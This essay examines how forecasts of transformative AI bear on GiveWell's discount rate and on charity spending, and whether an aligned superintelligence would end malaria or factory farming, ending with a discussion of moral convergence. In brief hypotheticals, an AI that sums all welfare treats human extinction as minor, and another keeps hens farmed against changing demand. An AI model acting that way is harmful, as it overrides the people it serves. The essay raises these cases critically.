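The main public argument about AI and discounting has been over GiveWell's rate for future income. The 4 per cent a year that OscarD criticised in 2022 had three parts:

- 1.7 percentage points because people will probably be richer later, and will then gain less from extra money.
- 0.9 points for benefits of income that GiveWell doesn't count directly, such as less stress and better nutrition, and that probably build on themselves over time.
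- 1.4 points for "temporal uncertainty", the allowance for catastrophes and other upheavals that OscarD thought too small.

OscarD worked out a replacement for the last part from Cotra's even odds of transformative AI by 2040, then 18 years away. If x is the chance in each year, and it never changes, then:

(1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x ≈ 3.8%

That is 2.4 points more than the 1.4 points GiveWell allows for upheavals of every kind. OscarD assumed that most of GiveWell's allowance was for dangers other than AI, rounded the increase up to 3 points to include them, and arrived at 7 per cent.

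Raising the discount rate from 4 to 7 per cent cuts the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 45 to 46 per cent, because the benefits are far off and the difference compounds each year. A single payment 21 years away would lose 45 per cent of its value from the same change, so the higher rate affects deworming in GiveWell's model roughly as if the whole benefit came 21 years after the pill.

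Bed nets were much less sensitive. OscarD's companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, quotes GiveWell as saying, "We don't discount mortality benefits in our cost-effectiveness analyses." GiveWell has explained that it counts both the deaths its top charities avert and the later earnings of the people they help, and applies the 4 per cent rate to the earnings. In a review for SoGive, Sanjay Joshi thought this inconsistent because a catastrophe would end lives as well as careers. Joshi tentatively recommended a rate of 4.8 per cent, which would cut the value of deworming by about 15 per cent.

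The companion post mainly proposed averaging the values given by a range of possible rates instead of using a single rate. This makes future benefits worth more, whereas a higher rate would make them worth less. At a 4 per cent rate, a benefit 40 years away is worth 21 per cent of its face value. Someone who thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent also has an average rate of 4 per cent, but should value the benefit at 28 per cent, halfway between 45 and 10. The further away the benefit is, the more its value depends on the chance that the world is fairly safe, because the dangerous case adds little to the average.

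GiveWell then paid Rethink Priorities for an outside review. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, written in mid-2023 after conversations with 15 experts and stakeholders, recommended 4.3 per cent. All of the increase came from a higher forecast of income growth and a corrected formula. The Rethink Priorities team kept the 1.4 percentage points for temporal uncertainty, but with low confidence and after spending less time on them than on other parts. It noted that organisations with links to effective altruism used anything from 0.1 to 2.3 per cent a year for existential risk. It also tentatively supported a lower rate for health benefits than for income, which would include only temporal uncertainty. The review didn't mention averaging over several rates because, according to a reply to OscarD in the comments, the team and GiveWell had agreed to leave it out of scope.

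Three evaluations and a summary of them followed in January 2026. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) says the evaluators agreed that GiveWell should not count a benefit for less merely because it comes later, but disagreed about health benefits and about how quickly extra money loses its value. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) endorsed raising the discount rate from 4 to 4.3 per cent while stressing "enormous uncertainty". *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) called either figure reasonable and the choice between them pointless, because the right rate probably differs by at least 0.3 percentage points from one region to another. All of them still treated 4 per cent as the rate GiveWell used.

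Kuruc and colleagues also report a criticism with larger consequences. GiveWell measures a gain in income as a percentage of the person's existing income, so a fixed sum counts for less as incomes grow. If incomes grow by 3.3 per cent a year, as Rethink Priorities forecast, discounting percentage gains at 4 per cent is equivalent to discounting dollars at about 7.4 per cent (1.04 × 1.033 = 1.074). People who compare GiveWell's rate with those of other organisations can therefore be comparing a rate for percentage gains with a rate for dollars. OscarD's 7 per cent also applied to percentage gains, and would be more than 10 per cent in dollars.

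### The chance of arrival and the chance of extinction

OscarD's 3.8 per cent is the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. As a discount, it treats every arrival as a total loss. GiveWell's definition partly invites this, because temporal uncertainty includes major economic changes as well as disasters. OscarD explained afterwards that the argument had implicitly assumed a world that moves quickly either to collapse or to growth of at least 20 per cent a year. But somebody who is worried only about extinction has to multiply the chance that AI has arrived by the chance that it kills everyone when it does:

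S(t) = 1 − (chance that AI has arrived by year t) × (chance that its arrival kills everyone)

At the 3.8 per cent rate, the project with 40 equal yearly benefits keeps 20 of its 40 units under the first method, which assumes that every arrival wipes out the remaining benefits. It keeps 38 under the second, which assumes that one arrival in ten kills everyone and the others leave the benefits alone. For a payment 21 years away, a fair stand-in for deworming, the loss is 55 per cent by the first method and about 5.5 per cent by the second.

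The mistake grows as the forecast dates get nearer. If we treat Toby Ord's central date of 2038 the way OscarD treated Cotra's, we get a yearly discount rate of 5.6 per cent from 2026. Kokotajlo's 2030 gives 15.9 per cent, and at that rate a payment 21 years away keeps less than 3 per cent of its value. Yet a person could share Kokotajlo's central date and still think extinction unlikely.

GiveWell's existing 1.4 points compound to a discount of about 25 per cent over 21 years, which is more than most of the extinction estimates in the table above would justify. Those points also have to cover wars, political collapse and everything else, so this doesn't prove that the figure is right. But an extinction risk of around 10 per cent is not enough to show that it is too low. The case for a much higher rate has to rest on the other two versions of the reset claim, in which AI arrives and people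 live, but the extra pay stops mattering.

### When the danger comes

A constant yearly rate also assumes that the danger never changes. The danger from AI might be mostly concentrated in a few years, around when systems become able to take over. If humanity survives those years, the risk could be far lower afterwards.

Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10 per cent over ten years, is equivalent to about 1.05 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of extinction within a century would be 65 per cent, which Hubinger never claimed. The project with 40 yearly benefits would keep 32.5 units at that constant rate, or 36.4 if the danger ended after the first decade.

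Spreading a risk too thinly causes the opposite error. In the exchange with Phib, a researcher at Giving What We Can took Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in a century, from all causes, and worked out that it comes to about 0.2 per cent a year. Phib suspected a misplaced decimal point, but the sum was right. At that rate the project would keep 38.5 of its 40 units. If the whole one-in-six risk fell at the end of year 5 and would kill everyone, it would keep only 34.2. (Giving What We Can actually used 3.5 per cent, with 5 per cent as a cautious alternative. It took the 3.5 from the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, mainly because a standard figure was easy to explain and defend.)

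Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive don't fit a constant rate either. A constant rate that gives a 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2030 leaves less than a 2 per cent chance of arrival after 2050. Kokotajlo, whose central date is 2030, gives at least a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2050. OscarD noticed this problem and wrote that a proper model would replace the single rate with a year-by-year estimate of the probability that no major change has happened yet.

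Nobody knows how sharply the danger peaks. The 2026 expert panel's median forecasts for rapid progress imply a catastrophe risk of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year from then to 2100, a gentle decline with no spike around 2030. But medians from separate questions don't necessarily describe what any one expert believes, and the catastrophe could fall well short of extinction. Someone who expects a short, dangerous transition should lower S(t) soon after it and then hold it nearly level. That favours benefits before the transition over those after it, but gives little reason to prefer a benefit in 2045 to one in 2060.

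### Fast and slow spending

Tristan Cook's 2022 proposal, *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, applies this to a funder who can spend a pot of money over many years. By "neartermists" Cook meant people who give to, or work on, global health and animal welfare. Each year the funder divides its spending between fast projects, which help only in the year the money is spent, and slow ones.

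Unspent money earns interest. Slow spending adds to a stock of improvements that produces benefits every year, though part of it wears away. Fast and slow spending both have diminishing returns, so the funder normally does some of each. The model weights each year's benefits by the chance that AGI has not arrived yet, and applies a separate discount for other risks. The funder may also learn that AGI is a year away, in which case it spends all its remaining money on fast projects.

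In Cook's first example, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. Money grows by 5 per cent a year, the separate discount is 3 per cent, and there is an even chance of a year's warning. AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance by 2061. The second example changes only these dates, to 2030 and 2040, and the funder then spends more on fast projects.

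A rough calculation that leaves out interest, the separate discount and diminishing returns helps show why. Suppose a slow project produces 1 unit of benefit in its first year and a fast one produces 5. By Cook's ratios, the slow project is then worth 20 units in the long run, as it would be if its yearly benefit shrank by 5 per cent a year. If AGI is as likely as in the first example and always ends the benefits when it arrives, the slow project is worth about 11.6 units. With the dates in the second example, it is worth about 7.8. That is still more than the fast project's 5, but by a much smaller margin, so diminishing returns push the funder towards fast projects sooner. The two projects would be worth the same if the yearly chance of AGI were about 16 per cent.

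Cook built the model as an illustration and warned that its results were sensitive to the inputs. The model also assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time. Some of the fast spending in the examples happens because the funder has already bought the best slow projects, not because of AI.

The fast project's advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that slow projects produce nothing once AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI is exactly one year away. On Cook's assumption, the slow project yields one unit and then stops, while the fast one yields five. If AGI instead ends the benefits only by killing everyone, and the chance of that is 10 per cent, the slow project's expected yield is 1 + (0.9 × 19), or 18.1 units. The fast project would then be better only if the chance of extinction were above 79 per cent.

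## Whether an aligned superintelligence would solve today's problems anyway

In the benevolent version of the reset claim, humanity survives and a superintelligence then removes the problem that an earlier project was working on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Lewis Bollard, who leads grantmaking for farm animals at Coefficient Giving, in an August 2025 interview that *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts. Patel asked whether Bollard was just trying to make conditions more tolerable for ten years, until AI solved the problem. For AI to erase a gain in this way, four things have to be true:

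1. The AI is able to solve the problem.
2. Whoever decides what the AI works on wants the problem solved.
3. Nothing blocks the solution.
4. The solution comes soon enough that earlier work saved little in the meantime.

Anyone who assumes a superintelligence has more or less granted the first premise. Whether assuming it is aligned also grants the second depends on what it is aligned with. The other two premises are about laws, factories, customers and dates, and they need separate arguments.

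### Disease

Disease is the easiest case for the argument, since almost everyone wants to eliminate diseases such as malaria. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after such AI first exists. If it first existed in 2030, that progress would be complete between 2035 and 2040.

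This is about a tenfold speed-up. Amodei was imagining millions of copies of a system that works at ten to a hundred times human speed, so he clearly expected something other than thinking to limit the speed of progress. Suppose finding a malaria vaccine takes ten years, and testing, approving and distributing it takes another six. An AI that found the vaccine overnight would cut the wait from sixteen years to six. A cleverer AI wouldn't shorten it further unless it also sped up testing, approval or distribution.

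A superintelligence could probably shorten clinical trials to some extent. Trials are large and slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than old ones, and a small trial is enough to show that a drug works if it cures nearly everyone. But researchers testing a vaccine against a mosquito-borne disease would still have to wait for mosquitoes to bite people, and they would have to wait two years to see a side effect that takes that long to appear.

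Regulators have started to use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration said it completed its first AI-assisted scientific review in mid-2025. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities discusses this in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* (2026), and much of the reasoning about food also applies to drugs. AI can summarise the literature and check the paperwork, but a human official may still have to make the decision, because somebody has to be legally accountable and the agency's reputation suffers if a product does harm. An agency could also fall behind if AI produces many more products that need approval, even though each review takes less time.

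Someone then has to deliver the treatment. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of smallpox was in 1977. Cheap deworming pills already exist, so there is hardly anything left to discover about treating worms. Coefficient Giving's plan for an institution to bring AI's benefits to the global poor makes sense only if those benefits might not reach them otherwise. AI might find methods that need less delivery, such as a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads by itself through wild mosquitoes, but governments would still have to allow its release.

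A well-meaning superintelligence probably would end malaria, but the premise about timing is weak. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so a six-year wait would mean about 3.6 million deaths. Two rounds of bed nets could prevent some of those deaths and wear out within that time.

### Whether farming would end by itself

In their 2025 review for animal advocates, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West expect some new technology to outcompete farmed animals. Tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons without anyone needing to care about the animals. Raising a whole chicken to eat part of it is wasteful, so a capable enough AI should find something better, though they don't claim to know what. If they are right, greater AI capability would be enough to end factory farming.

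The comparison with tractors is incomplete because farmers didn't mind what pulled the plough, whereas many people who buy meat do mind whether it came from an animal. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026) builds on this difference to make the strongest case that factory farming would survive. Cheap robots, cheap buildings and a better understanding of biology would make cultivated meat affordable, but they would also make animals cheaper to raise. If a year of conventional meat costs a millionaire $10 and a year of cultivated meat costs $10.25, the millionaire will buy whichever is more appealing. At present, only 13 per cent of consumers would prefer cultivated meat.

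The essay gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI makes cultivated meat possible, and a 40 per cent chance that meat produced without living animals then makes up most of the supply. Multiplying these gives a 32 per cent chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, to whom the essay replies, had put the second figure at 70 per cent. Neither estimate is much more than a guess. Even if most meat came from cells, the rest could still come from billions of animals.

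The 32 per cent also assumes that humans as we know them still exist. One commenter replied that AI safety researchers mostly don't expect this, and that those the commenter talks to usually think biological humans will survive as a minor group, a bit like the Amish. A company mining Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat. That seems a strong argument against expecting factory farms in space, but a weaker one about Earth, where people who eat meat already live. Another commenter suggested that digital minds might take the rest of the universe and leave Earth to biological humans, who could go on farming for centuries.

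### Bans, subsidies and promises

Even excellent cultivated meat could face obstacles. Eight American states have banned it, some temporarily, and Italy and Hungary have banned or restricted it. To show how the obstacles combine, McKay gives example odds: 95 per cent that AI solves the science, 85 per cent that factories can make the meat affordably, 50 per cent that regulators speed up, 40 per cent that political opposition eases and 70 per cent that consumers accept the result. If these are independent, the chance of all five is about 11 per cent.

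*AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a study of AI's near-term effects on the industry, provides some support for this ordering. If AI tools live up to their potential, the Rethink Priorities researchers expect institutions or consumers, rather than research, to become the binding constraint.

A commenter on McKay's post objected that regulators and political opposition "become meaningless in the face of superintelligence". Even AI that only matched very able humans, at low cost and in unlimited copies, would put nearly everyone out of work, and it is hard to believe that the farm lobby would carry on as before. McKay deliberately left superintelligence out and agrees that most of the conclusions wouldn't hold if it followed soon after AGI. Even so, multiplying the five odds is risky, because an AI that can clear one obstacle can probably clear several. If there is an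 even chance of a superintelligence that clears all five, and McKay's odds apply otherwise, the overall chance of clearing them all is about 56 per cent.

The objection also assumes that whoever controls the superintelligence would want these obstacles removed. A superintelligence could presumably defeat a ban on cultivated meat, but an obedient one would do so only if its operators told it to. If they respect the law or like the ban, the ban stays. So such obstacles disappear only if somebody powerful wants them gone or the institutions that enforce them collapse.

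*Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* suggests how that collapse could happen without anyone intending it. Farming uses relatively little intellectual labour, so smarter software might not affect it much directly, but the rapid growth in factories and robots that could follow might still displace the existing meat companies.

Vaintrob and West worry, however, that laws requiring government purchases, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep farms running after demand for meat has gone. They point out that the US Department of Agriculture already has instructions to buy "surplus" farm products, so raising animals can bring in revenue even when nobody wants the meat. They also note that American ports still pay many dockers whose jobs machines have taken over. The purchases would have to grow enormously to support today's number of animals, so this is a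 reason to expect some farming, but not all of it, to survive.

People can remove some of the obstacles before the transition. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* describes how, in May 2025, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, permitted cultivated meat under certain conditions. About two billion people might otherwise have had a religious reason to refuse it. That decision becomes more valuable if AI later makes the meat cheap enough to sell widely.

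A cage-free pledge could lose its force even if farming continues. Vaintrob and West doubt that McDonald's would keep a promise about eggs in an economy transformed by AI, and think McDonald's might not even exist. They looked at a cost-effectiveness model for the Polish branch of the animal charity Anima International. The model assumed that company commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. With a rough allowance for AI, the median fell to nine years. They don't strongly endorse that curve, but they would count no effects after the transition unless advocates had a specific reason to expect them to last.

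A commenter thought this too harsh and listed six ways the world might look in 2050, with the McDonald's pledge still in force in three. But in two of those three, AGI has either not arrived or changed the world only about as much as the internet did, so neither is evidence that a pledge would survive transformative AI. The third, in which everything changes but people still want McDonald's, is possible, and even a small chance of it has some value. But if the pledge lapses while people still farm hens, the hens could go back into cages.

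### The 2026 debate about animals

The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, held its *AGI & Animals Debate Week* from 23 to 29 March 2026. Members placed themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." In a comment on the main discussion thread, Toby Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), Steven Rouk saw a slight majority disagreeing in the final vote. The votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree".

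The positions are not reliable as probabilities. An earlier wording said "probably", which the organisers defined as a 70 per cent chance. The writer Michael Dickens, who thought the chance was about 70 per cent, wondered whether he should therefore vote in the exact middle. Jim Buhler voted for complete disagreement because he thought nobody should believe the statement, though he thought nobody should believe the opposite either.

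Many sceptics pointed out that industrial growth made people richer and healthier but also produced factory farming. Erich Grunewald accepted this but thought the pattern would reverse. He believed that people's attitudes to animals have improved, but that cheap meat has outweighed the improvement. Conventional meat has little room left to get cheaper or more convenient, while the alternatives have a lot, so at some point it should become easy for people to act on the concern they already have.

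OscarD, who made the earlier proposal about GiveWell's discount rate, similarly argued that when intelligence is almost free, people will no longer have to trade animals' welfare against cost, and that more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. This seems right about people who would give up factory farming if it cost them nothing. But once price stops mattering, a mild preference for "real" meat can determine what someone eats just as easily as a mild dislike of cruelty.

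Some years earlier, Bollard argued in *What could AI mean for animals?* that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over, but people choose not to. The meat industry has been quick to adopt technology that raises output and has mostly avoided technology that improves welfare, such as methods for sexing chicks before they hatch. More wealth would make better conditions easier to afford, but people would still have to choose to pay for them.

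Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the claim that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. On the first, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this because he expected AI to copy the human values of around 2025. On the second, animals simply do well in the worlds where humans do. He found this more plausible, since those worlds probably have rapid growth and new technology that make factory farming uneconomic. The reset claim requires only this weaker reading, because a cage-free pledge stops making a difference once farms close for lack of profit, even if attitudes toward hens haven't changed.

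For the same reason, low estimates from the debate don't necessarily count against the reset claim. Simon Eckerström Liedholm (2026), a researcher at the Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance of things going well for animals at about 30 per cent. Going well means that the balance of animals' good and bad experiences is meaningfully better than it is today and also positive overall. Most animals are wild, and Eckerström Liedholm focuses on them. Someone could expect every factory farm to close and still answer 30 per cent, because of starvation and disease in the wild or because people might take wild animals to other planets.

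Aidan Kankyoku asked a more practical question, whether ordinary alignment work can be trusted to take care of animals. According to the summary in *Best of*, a selection from the 18 posts written for the debate, he answered that people should be trying to lower even a 10 per cent chance that animals lose out in a future that is good for humans.

### What the AI is aligned with

An AI can be aligned in several senses. It might be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. A fully corrigible AI would work on whatever its operator asked. An AI might instead follow a constitution, a document that its developer uses in training to describe how it should behave. Or it might aim at what is good and decide for itself what that requires. These differences matter much more for a problem that nobody in charge has thought about than for one the operator already wants solved.

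| What the AI does | Malaria | Caged hens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys its operator | Works on it if the operator asks | Helps whoever is in charge, including an egg company |
| Follows a constitution | Helps people who ask, and goes further only if the document tells it to | Gives hens whatever weight the document gives them |
| Aims at what is good | Works on it unasked | Works on it unasked, if its idea of good includes hens |

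Albert's question, why anyone should work on problems that an aligned superintelligence will solve, makes sense for an AI of the last kind. But an AI company could fully succeed at building an obedient system and still leave every problem its users don't care about unsolved. Eckerström Liedholm thinks the most likely good future for humans is one in which AI shares roughly the values of an average person today. Those values allow factory farming, so successful alignment would result in this kind of indifference to animals.

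An AI's constitution can give animals more weight than the developer's customers do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models now mentions animal welfare, which is unusual. A review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, carried out before that update, found only two that explicitly mentioned it. The effect of a mention will depend on how the AI weighs animal welfare against a user's request. Eckerström Liedholm prefers open-ended guidance to a rule such as never helping to plan a meal with meat, which users would hate and an AI might apply stupidly in unusual cases.

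An AI that aims at what is good seems the best of the three, provided its makers get "good" right. Dickens, in *Which is better for sentient beings* (2026), points out that an AI that did what was truly ethical would be ideal by definition. The realistic comparison is with an AI that does what its creators, or people in general, think is ethical. Dickens also considers an AI that has a few core values but otherwise accepts correction. He thinks this is probably better than an AI that accepts no correction, though mistakes in those values would still be permanent.

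A more ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. People might still disagree after doing this. Adrià Moret has proposed a version that directly includes the interests of all sentient beings. Nobody knows how to build either version, and Eckerström Liedholm warns that trying could be dangerous. Small animals are so numerous that an AI that simply added up everyone's welfare might treat human extinction as a minor loss if it helped marine crustaceans.

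Concern for animals can also go wrong in less dramatic ways. Vaintrob and West imagine that animal farming is about to disappear because it is no longer profitable. An AI with fixed ideas about how farmers should treat hens might then keep some farms going to run them properly. Vaintrob and West also doubt that good values would be enough if AI systems had to compete. Farmers today who care about animals still have to match their competitors' prices, and an AI that gave up profit for the sake of hens could lose out to one that didn't.

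### What capability can do without care

Capability alone is enough to solve a problem when the people who control the AI want the solution for their own reasons. Cancer and dementia are examples, because rich and powerful people get them too. Capability may also be enough when a new product is so much better than the old one that people switch without having to think about the old one's victims, as Vaintrob and West expect to happen in farming.

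Ending malaria requires somebody to care about it, though perhaps not very much. People with malaria have little money to spend on a cure, but hardly anyone would oppose one. If AI made eradication cheap, one rich donor and the agreement of the governments concerned might be enough. Fighting parasitic worms also requires somebody to care a little, and that is already true today.

Getting hens out of cages is harder, because farmers have always known how to do it and an AI wouldn't be supplying missing knowledge. It will happen only if people stop wanting eggs from hens or somebody with power over farms decides that the hens matter. Wild animals depend most on someone caring about them, since no company makes money by relieving a sparrow's hunger and many people would rather leave nature alone.

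This makes the benevolent argument hard to use against work on moral attitudes. Someone who says that AI will end cages because its makers will care about hens is relying on the same concern that advocates are trying to spread. The advocates' work would be redundant only if the makers, or the AI, would come to care about hens without it.

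## Whether different starting values would lead to the same outcome

Someone who accepts that an AI might start out with no concern for hens can still argue that it would acquire some. On this view, people and AIs with different values would arrive at the same ones if they reflected for long enough. This is known as moral convergence. If it happens, a superintelligence built by an egg company will end up with the same values as one built by an animal charity, and work that improves values now can't change where the world ends up.

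Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines at length the idea that different starting values would lead to the same outcome. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper believed it. If the idea is right, even a world dictator could, under the right conditions, work out what makes a future valuable and then bring such a future about.

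Besides eventual agreement, the argument requires the people or AIs in power to do the reflecting and act on the result before anyone makes an irreversible decision. But the shared values don't have to be good ones for the reset claim to hold. If everyone ended up equally indifferent to hens, a campaign that had made people care about them in 2030 would make just as little difference in the end.

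### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI should do what people would want after learning and thinking more. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

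Yudkowsky's AI would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity. It would predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, and it would act where those predicted wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would shut down or call a programmer.

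Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that a single unifying theory of morality was waiting to be found, so he wasn't predicting that everyone would agree. He also didn't know whether different reasonable ways of setting up the procedure would produce the same outcome. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later restatement of his position, describes combining the "possible reflective equilibria" of the whole species. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together, and the plural allows for more than one.

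He did want to stop the outcome from depending on the programmers' own moral views. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and honestly fearing they would get it wrong, and asked what advice he would want them to follow. He wanted them to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world, so he gave himself the same advice.

Since the procedure starts from the minds of people alive at the time, a change in their attitudes could affect the result. Earlier campaigning against cages would make no difference if everyone would come to oppose them after learning enough. If only some people would, the result would depend on how many did and how strongly they felt. The hens would have no say at first, because Yudkowsky would begin with humans and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He thought reflection might well help animals, and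 suggested that our wiser selves might regard keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether convergence would be widespread, accurate and motivating. Most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view, or something close to it, and want to act on it. They would also need to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who cares about freeing hens but not about doing what is best would keep freeing hens even after learning that something else mattered more.

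People with very different outlooks already want health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason for optimism. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. But with advanced enough technology, the one who values only pleasure might want to put everyone into a uniform state of bliss in which they had hardly any preferences.

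Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. When values converge this way, the result depends on who has the power to apply pressure.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot in any direction will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, Forethought models each person's views as a random walk. The expected gap between two people then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection makes it ten times as wide.

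This is a good reason not to infer much from present agreement. It doesn't show that people would drift apart, because a random walk leaves out any pull towards the truth or towards a shared human nature, and believers in convergence think there is such a pull. We can add one to see what it would do to an earlier gain. Suppose each round of reflection closes a fraction k of the distance between a person's views and some common point. If a campaign moves that person's starting views by a distance d, then after n rounds the average difference it makes is:

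remaining difference = d × (1 − k)^n

If there is no pull, k is zero and all of d remains on average, though random drift may obscure it. If k is 10 per cent, only about half of 1 per cent of d remains after 50 rounds. So a modest pull would erase a change in attitudes if reflection went on long enough, but nobody knows whether k is above zero.

Some moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI that could predict the consequences might settle the argument. Someone who buys eggs from caged hens because they think hens can't suffer might change their mind after seeing better evidence. But that evidence wouldn't persuade someone who already knows that hens suffer and doesn't mind.

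Past moral progress looks like more promising evidence that different starting values would lead to the same outcome. Countries have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. But modern people judge this history by modern values, so it is bound to look like progress to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest three other explanations for it. Liberal values might have spread by luck, and might not have spread if Germany had won the Second World War or China had industrialised first. Liberal values might suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once AI does the work. Or countries may have become more alike because that made it easier to trade and avoid war.

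It isn't clear that values are still converging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that Western countries and the rest of the world have moved further apart over the last forty years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Forethought cites their research without having vetted it.

The record is particularly discouraging for animals. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting, going on strike and arguing their case. Farmed animals can't do these things, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

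### Better advice and more money

Superintelligent advisers might succeed where human moral thinkers have failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted by Forethought, that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it. He compares even the most admired human thinkers to "dogs walking on their hind legs" because they can barely do philosophy at all. An AI much better at ethics might find arguments no human had thought of, and could simulate what a person would believe after millions of years of reflection.

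People would still have to ask for this advice and then take it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme rather than whether it is a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner who, after countless years of reflection, might decide that the partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would cancel the present if told they would eventually reach this conclusion. An argument might also take too long to understand for anyone to be persuaded in a reasonable time. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

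Wealth could make people more generous, because they run out of useful things to buy for themselves but there is usually more good they could do for others. Forethought represents this by writing a person's utility as f(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on doing good, and f(x) rises more and more slowly as x grows. If f(x) is 100 times the natural logarithm of x, the person spends the first 100 units of income on themselves and the rest on doing good. They give away half of an income of 200 units and 99.99 per cent of an income of a million.

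Some selfish desires might never run out. A person could want twice as many years of bliss, twice as many copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rival. Billionaires today give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. That comparison understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Forethought roughly estimates that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what they actually spend. Both figures are well below what the formula predicts for people that rich, and the money doesn't necessarily go to the right cause.

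Patient altruists might also save more than other people and eventually control most of the world's wealth. That would take time, and they may not have enough if people make the most important decisions soon after AGI arrives.

### What metaethics predicts

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill try to show that it is doubtful whichever metaethical view is correct.

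According to moral realism, some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks. If so, good enough reasoners might all discover the same moral truths, as mathematicians do with mathematical ones. But the truth might be very far from what people want, and some would be reluctant to act on it. Realists disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. If these beliefs do, people might avoid learning anything that would make them give up what they enjoy. If not, everyone could agree that caging hens is wrong and still buy the eggs, just as many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

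Subjectivists think that what is good depends on people's attitudes. On the simplest version, an outcome is better if you prefer it, so "accurate" convergence would require the whole world to adopt your present preferences. On more sophisticated versions, an outcome is better if you would prefer it after an ideal process of learning and reflection. Convergence is then possible again, but only if different people's ideal processes would lead them to the same preferences.

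Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with different starting values would reach the same outcome, because too many questions would remain open. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. People would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuition against simplicity and how far to let reflection take them from their present views. Forethought refers readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for a longer version of this argument. Someone who works on a chicken farm and then reads moral philosophy may also reach different conclusions from someone who does these in the opposite order, and a subjectivist cannot appeal to an independent truth to decide which order was better.

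The philosopher Michael Smith argued for convergence in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He claimed that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational beings would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. This includes every possible rational being, so it would include AIs. He thought we could be fairly confident that they would converge, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked hopeless.

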